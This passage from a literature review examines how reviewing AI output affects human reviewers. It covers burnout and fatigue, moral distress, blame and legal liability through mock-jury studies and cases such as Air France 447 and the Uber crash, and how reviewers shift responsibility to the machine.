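AI can even add work. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it shortened reading times for normal scans but could lengthen them for abnormal ones. According to Parikh and Lexa, some radiologists now write into their reports why they disagree with a false flag, apparently because they worry about lawsuits, and come to resent doing so. If the reviewer in the earlier worked example spent two minutes explaining why she disagreed with each of the 1,089 false flags she sees in a year, she would spend about 36 hours on it, nearly a working week.

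### Office workers and "brain fry"

The Boston Consulting Group study *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 American employees of large companies. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue caused by using AI tools too much or monitoring them constantly. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. Many described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from their computers. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced brain fry.

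Brain fry differs from burnout. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, notes that people who used AI for routine tasks had less burnout but no less mental fatigue. Someone could therefore enjoy her job more because she has less drudgery, and still finish the day unable to think clearly.

BCG sells advice to companies adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. This could bias its findings in either direction, since evidence that AI exhausts people might discourage clients from buying it or persuade them that they need help managing it. A more important limitation is that few of these workers were reviewers like the benefits officer. Many used AI to do their own work, often several tools at once. Brain fry was most common in marketing, followed by human resources. Legal staff, who presumably do a lot of careful checking, reported very little mental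 fatigue.

Checking documents written with AI may be closer to the benefits officer's work. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe how a colleague can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the author of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed those shares. Some reviewers cope by letting things through. Experts were burning out and leaving in the organisations Tate and Yang spoke to, and the two warn that the junior staff who replace these experts may be more willing to trust AI output.

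The evidence comes from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the mechanism is plausible. If producing something with AI takes a tenth of the effort but checking it takes as much as before, reviewers will fall behind unless someone limits the volume or hires more reviewers.

### Too much to check, or too little to do

Reviewers can also suffer from having too little to think about. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes two burdens. The verification burden is the effort of judging output that reviewers did not produce and whose reasoning they can't inspect. Vigilance atrophy is the loss of attention and skill that occurs when the system is nearly always right and reviewers have little to do.

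The reviewer in the worked example has both problems. On an average day she gets about six flagged cases, five of them flagged wrongly, and has to find a reason to dismiss each of those five. The other 94 or so cases are unflagged and almost always sound.

Hallsworth suspects that large language models make both burdens worse. Their output often includes fluent explanations and caveats, which can give the impression that the system has already checked the answer. A reviewer who believes this may relax. If she then catches a serious error, she may stop trusting any of the output and feel she has to check everything, which is exhausting.

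Boredom could also lead to a kind of burnout that the radiology surveys would miss. Hallsworth imagines professionals who used to find purpose in exercising their judgement and now watch a machine do it for them. A radiologist in this position might be well rested and kind to her patients but feel that she no longer contributes anything. A reduced sense of effectiveness is one of the three parts of burnout, but Liu and colleagues counted only the other two, so they would not have classed her as burned out.

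The remedies for overload and boredom conflict. An overloaded reviewer needs less to check, while a bored one needs more demanding work, such as reading some cases without the AI. If a hospital reduced false flags, its reviewers would have less to verify but also longer stretches in which nothing happened. Removing the easy cases might make the work more stressful, according to Parikh and Lexa, who point out that normal scans let a radiologist rest and remind her what healthy anatomy looks like.

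Hallsworth's account is an argument, supported by older research on automation and by the BCG survey. It helps explain why the question of whether AI review causes burnout may have no single answer. A benefits officer who sees only the hard exceptions and a radiologist who approves one normal scan after another are both reviewers, but their working days have little in common. Hallsworth also thinks one person can carry both burdens, becoming too tired to catch errors and then no longer caring whether she catches them.

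### Does moral distress add to burnout?

Moral distress could contribute to burnout on top of the workload. Most of the research on this comes from health care and isn't about AI.

Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals*, combined 14 studies of nurses, doctors and other health workers. The average correlation between moral distress and emotional exhaustion was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.39). Each therefore accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other, although they describe the correlation as strong in their abstract. Correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, and all but one study took measurements at a single time.

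*Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians* (Tutty, West and colleagues, 2026) found a closer connection in a survey of 5,741 doctors, who rated their moral distress at work over the past two weeks from 0 to 10. Of those who answered 0, 18% were burnt out, compared with 92% of those who answered 10. The correlation was 0.55 with emotional exhaustion and 0.50 with depersonalisation. A single question about recent distress may partly measure how miserable people are at work in general, which could explain why these figures are higher than the average in the meta-analysis. Also, most of the doctors contacted did not reply.

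Many doctors had either high moral distress or burnout, but not both. Among those with low moral distress, 31% were burnt out, and a quarter of those with high moral distress were not. The 195 radiologists in the survey were about as likely to report high distress as specialists in internal medicine, but the survey had no question about whether they used AI.

Tutty and colleagues did not adjust the link between distress and burnout for workload. This is a serious gap because a heavy workload can cause both, which would make them rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. A nurse with too many patients is tired and also has to leave some of them without the care she thinks they need. *Moral Distress, Professional Burnout, and Potential Staff Turnover in Intensive Care Nursing*, a study of nurses in Latvia, found that burnout and moral distress both tended to be higher among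 those who felt more overworked. Poor management may have a similar effect. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers*, a survey of 2,004 staff at American veterans' hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that lack of support from managers and lack of say over one's own job predicted a higher risk of moral injury, and that burnout had similar predictors.

Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence about cause. Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, surveyed staff at a Toronto hospital six times between September 2020 and February 2022. Among the 151 people they analysed, all of whom worked closely with patients, those with more moral distress in spring 2021 had more emotional exhaustion and depersonalisation the following winter, after allowing for age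 and whether they were nurses.

People with more depersonalisation in autumn 2020 also reported more moral distress the next spring. Exhaustion did not predict later moral distress once the researchers had allowed for depersonalisation. The link with depersonalisation is surprising, since someone who has stopped caring about patients should find it less distressing to treat them badly. Maunder and colleagues suggest that detachment may be a defence that people adopt when they still care, or a sign that their burnout has reached a later stage.

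It is uncertain whether moral distress came before burnout in this study. The researchers measured moral distress only once, so it may have begun long before that spring. When they predicted burnout in the final winter, they did not adjust for earlier burnout or workload. A nurse who was exhausted and distressed throughout the pandemic would fit the pattern even if her distress had never made her exhaustion worse.

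People with moderate or high moral distress were more likely to be considering leaving their jobs than people with minimal distress, even after adjusting for exhaustion and depersonalisation, two components of burnout. Moral distress could therefore lead a reviewer to leave even if it didn't add to her burnout.

*Moral distress or workplace recognition?* (2026), a study of 281 Swiss nurses and midwives, is another reason for caution. It accounted for workload, staffing, autonomy and recognition at work, and its conclusions about morally troubling events depended heavily on the statistical method used. Moral distress probably adds to burnout beyond the effect of workload, though nobody yet knows how much. The link appears in many groups, and guilt or helplessness could plausibly wear anyone down.

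### From distress to burnout, and from burnout to more harm

Guilt may lead to exhaustion. A radiologist who believes she missed a tumour may lie awake over it and read every later scan twice. *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians’ Wellbeing*, a review, describes a study by Dale and colleagues that followed 265 American health workers. Burnout was more strongly linked to what people thought they had done wrong than to what they had seen others do. Tutty and colleagues cite a similar finding, that taking part in a morally injurious event was more likely to lead to burnout, while witnessing one was more likely to make people leave. Neither finding was specific to people who, like the radiologist, acted in good faith and learned of the harm later.

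Helplessness may lead to detachment instead. A benefits officer whose objections never change anything might stop thinking about the claimants to protect himself. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Dimensionality of Moral Distress Among Emergency Nurses in a Non‐Western Context*, distress over poor communication and lack of autonomy was more strongly linked to burnout than distress over the wishes of patients' families. But the first kind of distress predicted exhaustion as well as depersonalisation, so helplessness seems to do more than make people detached. These nurses, too, were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether the distress came before the burnout.

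Burnout may cause further mistakes. Parikh and Lexa cite a meta-analysis in which burnt-out doctors were involved in about twice as many patient safety incidents. Some of that link could exist because serious incidents cause burnout. In the BCG survey, people with brain fry also reported making more mistakes, both minor and major, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*.

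Even a modest loss of attention could lead to more harm. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example becomes so tired that she catches only 30% of the 22 problems the AI leaves unflagged each year, instead of half. She would then miss about 15 of them instead of 11. With the 4 true flags she wrongly dismisses, the problems she fails to catch would rise from 15 to about 19 a year. She would still be following the procedure, and if she heard about any of the four additional people harmed, she would have a new reason for distress.

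Researchers have tested only some of these links on people who work with AI output.

| Possible link | Tested among people who work with AI? |
|---|---|
| Frequent AI use leads to burnout | Partly; one survey of radiologists found more burnout with frequent use, another found less with longer use |
| Heavy oversight leads to mental fatigue | Partly, in one survey of office workers |
| Alert fatigue leads to moral distress | Partly, in the survey of Romanian nurses, which measured both at once |
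| Guilt over a harmful decision leads to exhaustion | Apparently not |
| Being unable to change decisions leads to detachment | Apparently not |
| Burnout leads to more missed errors | Not directly; office workers with brain fry reported more mistakes of their own |

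## Who is blamed when a reviewed AI decision causes harm?

The patient could blame the radiologist for the missed tumour, the hospital that set her workload, or the company that sold the program. In experiments, people readily blame the radiologist, and how much depends partly on what the AI found. There is much less evidence about how real courts treat people who review AI.

### The moral crumple zone

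When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed even though she had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intends it to.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the pilots suddenly had to fly without the autopilot or the usual protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came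 back.

French investigators described both the confusing feedback and the crew's mistakes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

The pilots made a fatal error, which Elish doesn't deny, but the rules made it hard to find any other kind of error. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Something similar can happen in a hospital when a program only supports decisions, because every wrong decision is then officially the doctor's.

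Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain. Robodebt was similar in that the corruption findings, which came after years of inquiries, were against two officials rather than compliance officers.

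By this reasoning, the nurse whose alert never came is less likely to be blamed than the radiologist, because anyone can now point to the shadow on the scan. But Elish studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

### The Uber test car

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Her death fits the idea only partly, because the safety driver was negligent. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was that the driver, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to relax when the automation seemed to be working.

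Uber's software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the company had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time.

Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A year later, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture”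 contributed to fatal crash*).

Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the NTSB also criticised Uber publicly and in detail. The case is weak evidence of what would happen to a reviewer who had done everything her job required, since Vasquez had not. It does show that when several parties contribute to a death, the person closest to it can be the only one to receive a criminal penalty. There may be an innocent explanation, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a company's safety culture was criminally bad.

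### The liability sink

Elish was writing about public blame. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about legal liability in England. They fear that clinicians will draw legal claims away from everyone else who helped to build, buy and run an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

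Suppose a program recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds. She can accept the recommendation or override it, but she has little influence over how the program works. NHS England's guidance still requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

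If the patient is harmed, his lawyers have practical reasons to claim against the doctor. To win a product liability case against the software company, they would have to prove a defect in an opaque system. Software supplied without hardware also does not seem to count as a product under the main English statute, which dates from 1987. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. Her employer is also liable for her negligence (vicarious liability), so the patient can expect to receive any money he wins.

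The doctor will therefore rarely pay the damages herself. But vicarious liability requires a finding that she was at fault, and Smith and colleagues point out that a lawsuit can harm her professionally and personally even if she doesn't pay. The arrangement also gives software companies little reason to fix faults that don't hurt their profits. The doctor can in principle ask the company to contribute to the damages, but she must prove that it was also liable, and its contract may exclude such claims.

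Lawton and colleagues describe a risk that clinicians will be held liable, but don't count how many claims have ended that way. Clinicians do seem to expect it. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), NHS clinicians held mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth, using simulated AI tools and actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Radiologists elsewhere are less certain. Parikh and Lexa cite a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

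### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how a radiologist's disagreement with AI affects blame. In the study, 652 adults in the United States read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed a cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). Participants answered whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient or family suing.

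The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in two the AI had found it. Some participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

| Version of the story | Found against the radiologist, brain bleed | Found against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
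| AI also missed it; 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI passes as clear that contain the abnormality. At 1%, one in every hundred scans passed as clear is a miss. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. At 50%, half the flags are false alarms. The AI in the earlier worked example had a false omission rate of about 0.1% and a false discovery rate of about 85%.

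In the brain bleed story, people found against a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI significantly more often than against one who had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the result did not differ significantly from the version without AI. That does not help the radiologist in the lung tumour case, whose program also left the scan unmarked. In the cancer story closest to hers, 63.5% of people still found against the radiologist.

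Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist who missed the bleed, but the results for the cancer story are weaker. Each version of that story had about 136 readers if the groups were equal in size, so drops of six or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the results may differ between the two stories because people saw one outcome as more serious than the other.

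Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes. This is a natural explanation for the effect of the false discovery rate. The false omission rate may work differently. An AI that is wrong about only one in a hundred "clear" scans sounds very good, so people may have concluded that the bleed it missed was hard to see.

It is less clear that the disclosures improved people's judgements. If half of all flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again carefully. A radiologist who dismisses such a flag could deserve more blame than one who dismisses a flag from an AI that is nearly always wrong. The figure is still useful because it shows that disagreeing with the AI is a normal part of the job. The reviewer in the worked example correctly dismisses more than a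 thousand false flags a year and wrongly dismisses about four true ones, but a jury would hear about only one of those four mistakes.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old patient with a possible stroke. An AI correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist reported none. The patient received t-PA, a drug that treats strokes caused by a clot but can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

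In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of the 142 people who read this version (75%) found against the radiologist. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with its result, and 74 of 140 people (53%) found against the radiologist. The conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the earlier study's figure for a radiologist without AI. Reading first may therefore remove most of the penalty. Participants had learned that radiologists must show the care, skill and knowledge that their colleagues ordinarily use. An independent reading is some evidence of care, so participants had a reason to be more lenient. That reading might still have made no difference to a patient whose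 bleed the radiologist could not see either time.

The finding covers a single story in which the AI was right, so it does not show whether an earlier reading would protect someone like the radiologist in the lung tumour case, who read the scan after a program had left it unmarked. Two readings also take longer than one, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

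Fear of the AI penalty could change decisions before anyone is harmed. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists now have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because being wrong would count against them. The radiologist's caution then leads to needless tests and worry for patients. If the reviewer in the worked example upheld every flag to protect herself, she would avoid the 4 wrong dismissals a year but cause false alarms for 1,089 people.

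Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an older experiment that also suggests agreeing with the AI is safer. In it, 2,000 American participants judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who followed AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment were probably safer from a lawsuit than many people assume.

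### Does a doctor's involvement shield the hospital?

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for a harmful event when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. They were also more likely to say they would complain or consider legal action.

According to Cambridge Judge Business School, a companion study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. The AI either did the main task with limited oversight, produced an output that the doctor then reviewed, or informed an assessment the doctor was making independently. Participants blamed the hospital less and were less inclined to complain under the third arrangement, which involved the doctor most.

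So a doctor's presence may not be enough to protect the hospital if she mainly checks what the AI has produced, as many reviewers do. This agrees with the second mock-jury experiment, in which people were more lenient when the radiologist had formed a view before seeing the AI's result. But the measures described in these accounts concern the hospital, so they don't show whether blame that moves away from it disappears or shifts to the doctor.

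The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable if the collaboration is real. But a hospital could advertise its doctors' close involvement while giving them only ninety seconds per scan, and the doctors would then appear to have had far more control than they did. A moral crumple zone could form this way without anyone openly blaming the doctors.

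### The "superhuman" burden, and the case for a final decision-maker

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers (2025) argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* that hospitals demand the impossible of doctors by expecting them to use AI to avoid mistakes and also to know when the AI is mistaken. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes the article as calling this burden "almost superhuman."

In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil links the burden on doctors to a tendency to see them as having extraordinary mental and moral capacity. People expect doctors to get every decision right, even though doctors don't choose which systems the hospital buys and vendors don't reveal how the algorithms work. The article cites research in which people consistently saw doctors as more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for harm involving AI.

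The mock-jury results support part of this argument. Jurors assigned extra blame to doctors who rejected correct advice, but not to those who accepted a false all-clear. The experiments did not cover a doctor who follows a false alarm and orders a harmful treatment, and people might judge that doctor more harshly.

Doctors have always had to interpret imperfect tests, and interpreting an ordinary blood test is not considered a superhuman burden. AI differs in at least two ways. It often gives a conclusion rather than a measurement, so a doctor who disagrees leaves a record of having overruled it. The doctor may also have little idea for which kinds of patient its conclusions are wrong. Both problems shrink as doctors learn more about a system's errors, so the burden seems to depend on how hospitals introduce AI rather than on AI itself.

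One can argue, however, that whoever makes the final decision should answer for it. Smith and colleagues set out this view before rejecting it, but there are good reasons for it. The doctor can examine the patient and has the authority to refuse the AI's advice. An injured patient also needs someone to turn to who cannot just blame a machine. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because holding a machine accountable would not serve justice. Reviewers might also check less carefully if they knew nobody would hold them accountable.

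Some of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. A person can be a cause of an event, have duties that come with a role, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. The radiologist's signature was a cause of the delayed diagnosis, and reading the scan was her duty. Neither fact is enough to decide whether a court should find her negligent or whether she deserves moral blame.

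Porter and colleagues also set conditions for giving someone a duty. Among other things, the person must be able to carry it out with the support available, and it must not conflict with their other duties. They give the example of a driver who is unrealistically expected to take over instantly from an autonomous car. A hospital violates these conditions if it asks a radiologist to catch every error the AI makes while working at a speed that guarantees she will miss some.

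The case for a final decision-maker is strong only when the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to decide differently.

### Mock verdicts and real cases

Participants in these experiments each read a short description online and answered alone. A real jury would hear expert witnesses on how easy the bleed was to see and discuss the case before deciding. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient also has to prove that the mistake caused the harm, which can be difficult if the tumour was already advanced. The percentages are most useful for comparing versions of a story and do not predict how often radiologists lose in court.

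Even so, mock verdicts can matter to cases that never reach a jury. Most malpractice claims settle privately, according to Penn State, and hospitals decide whether to settle partly by guessing what a jury would do. If a hospital's lawyers think an ignored AI flag will look terrible to jurors, they may pay to avoid a trial, and a careful radiologist will never have the chance to show in court that they took care.

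Private settlements also make it hard to know how the law treats reviewers. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that legal questions about clinical AI remain largely unanswered. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the law in the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in health care. That fits Lawton and colleagues' fear, but the article predates the use of much of today's AI.

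Precedents from older technology are clearer, but they differ on who is responsible. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command of an American aircraft directly responsible for its operation, and according to a 1983 review that Elish cites, courts had consistently treated the pilot as ultimately liable, even when an autopilot was flying. The Therac-25 lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber settled, no jury had to divide responsibility for Herzberg's death between the driver and the company.

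The risks may differ for a reviewer outside medicine. The benefits officer is more likely to face an appeal, a complaint or a disciplinary hearing than a malpractice claim, and none of these experiments tested how people would judge him.

### How expected blame could deepen distress

Some clinicians already imagine being blamed for harm caused by AI decisions. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist described a hypothetical case in which a psychiatrist trusts a machine's judgement about a patient who then dies by suicide, and concluded that "it's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI.

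*Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* found similar fears about software that estimates which patients are at risk of suicide. Clinicians thought they could be sued for not responding to a warning or responding too slowly. One imagined being off sick for a few days while a warning went unanswered. Another thought the liability would be smaller if a whole team could see the risk score.

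Such fears could cause moral distress even when no harm occurs. Suppose a radiologist is confident that a flag is false but orders another scan because overruling the AI could ruin her if she is wrong. She may have to do this many times a year. Her situation closely fits Jameton's narrow definition of moral distress.

Blame can make it harder for a reviewer to recover after a real harm. A claim of negligence contradicts the reassurance that she followed the procedure, and it comes from people with a financial reason to press it. If the hospital's lawyers tell her not to contact the patient, she can't offer the explanation she may want to give out of agent-regret. And if her managers blame her for a failure they had been warned about, she may suffer moral injury in Shay's sense.

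Lawton and colleagues suggest that AI could also make the second victim experience worse by making incidents harder to learn from. Clinicians often cope with an incident by learning from it and changing how they work, but if nobody can explain why the AI went wrong, the only lesson may be to stop trusting it. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no measurements for it. Patil likewise says that the predicted link with burnout extends general research on people who constantly second-guess themselves, which was not specific to doctors.

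The surveys offer related evidence but don't test the link between expecting blame and distress. Parikh and Lexa cite one in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress for breast imaging specialists and affected over 52% of them. In another, legal troubles were common among neuroradiologists and contributed to burnout. Both surveys concern lawsuits in general, so they can't show how much worse it is to expect blame for an AI's mistake. The mock-jury experiments on blame didn't measure its effect on the person who receives it, and the survey of Romanian nurses' distress didn't measure how much blame they expected.

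## When do reviewers shift responsibility to the machine or to others?

A reviewer who expects blame for a harmful decision has a reason to say that the system made it, and sometimes that is true. A Polish job adviser whose manager forbade overrides can truthfully say "the system decided" about a jobseeker's category, but if the benefits officer says the same about a flag he could have questioned, he is leaving out his own part in the decision. A listener can't tell whether such an account is accurate or evasive without knowing what the reviewer could have found out and what he could have done about it.

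Other people can also share the responsibility. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for staff and equipment. A patient may still sue the attending doctor personally. They think nobody answers for a harm when a hospital manages this spread of responsibility badly. An accurate account therefore usually includes people's names. The adviser can say who forbade overrides, and that person can explain why.

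Outsiders also consider how much control a reviewer had. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three descriptions of a legal decision that had put too little weight on mitigating information. People rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the AI had only searched and organised documents. The rating fell to 4.44 when the AI had made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and to 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors.

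### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers feel less responsible when an AI narrows their choices. They asked 274 people online to each oversee ten 40-second flights of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each flight, an alarm signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

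In each of the first nine flights, one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed out that action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else and saw less of a causal link between what they did and the crash. Two actions were enough to keep the feeling of responsibility, since people with two did not differ significantly from people with four or six. The effect was large, and a standard conversion of the published test result suggests that the number of actions accounted for about 35% of the variation in how people ranked on this question.

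It is less clear whether people shifted responsibility to the machine. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The results section shows no significant change for the developer but a significant difference for the AI (p < 0.01), with a gap between people who had one action and people who had six. The text doesn't make clear which of these two groups held the AI more responsible. By the same conversion, the number of actions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in judgements of the AI, so most of the change was in how people judged their own responsibility.

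Nobody could have saved the tenth drone. The people with one action were therefore right to feel less responsible for losing it, but the people with two actions also couldn't prevent the crash and felt responsible anyway, presumably because they seemed to have a real choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". For example, an employer could keep an override button that rarely helps, and reviewers might then feel guilty about outcomes they could not change.

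The group with one action made the most correct decisions, but only because the AI had removed every wrong answer. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that both gaps widened over the ten flights. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale went with about five percentage points more correct decisions. This doesn't show that autonomy improved their decisions, because participants learned the result after every flight, and repeatedly saving the drone may have made them feel more in control.

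Neither paper measured guilt or moral distress. The questionnaire included items on stress and tiredness, but the papers do not report the answers. The participants presumably had little experience flying drones, the task took about 40 minutes, and no real people were harmed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the people who felt less responsible were also less upset, or how a radiologist would feel about a real patient.

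### Taking on more responsibility because of an AI

Working with an AI can also make people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. In three of them, participants imagined approving bank loans with one teammate, either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a harmful mistake, but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all).

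| Mistake | Own share, with an AI | Own share, with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302 people) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Loans that customers could not afford (296 people) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated in a later study | 55.6 | 45.3 |

With a colleague, people on average kept less than half of the responsibility every time. Part of the effect may therefore be that people find it easier to share blame with a colleague than with a machine. In the remaining study, participants judged someone else's team and saw the human as freer to act than the AI. This difference in perceived freedom statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they gave the human.

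These results seem to conflict with the drone experiment, but the two made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI without restricting what the participant could do, whereas Faas and colleagues kept the AI and took choices away. In both, people appear to have felt more responsible when they thought they had been free to act. A reviewer with a nominal right to override could therefore feel very responsible, even if she had too little time to use it. The bank studies were not preregistered, though, and recorded only what people said about an imagined mistake.

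Not everyone reacts the same way. In the test-marking workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, one participant felt safer and less lonely because the AI could share responsibility for the outcome. Self-reports may also differ from indirect measures. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack at the risk of collateral damage. The cadets reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of two AIs. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome, was higher in morally difficult trials than in easier ones, but this comparison does not show that the AI strengthened the feeling.

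### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people suspend their moral standards so that they can do things they would normally condemn and not feel guilty. Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to people who use AI. Three of Bandura's mechanisms could apply to the benefits officer. He could displace responsibility by telling himself that the system flagged the claimant and his agency told him to act on flags. He could diffuse it by thinking of everyone else who had handled the file. Or he could minimise the harm by assuming that she would appeal and soon get her money back.

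Any of these thoughts could be true. They become disengagement when he uses them to avoid finding out more. If he tells himself that she can appeal but never asks how long an appeal takes, he protects himself from learning that she could lose her flat before the appeal is decided.

Mensch and Ochasi also discuss moral justification (excusing a harm by pointing to a worthy purpose) and dehumanisation (no longer seeing the victim as a person). They argue that AI makes all of these easier, but they offer no new data. Developers may shift responsibility too. Mensch and Ochasi cite interviews by Nichol and colleagues in which many developers of medical AI distanced themselves from responsibility for the harm it might cause.

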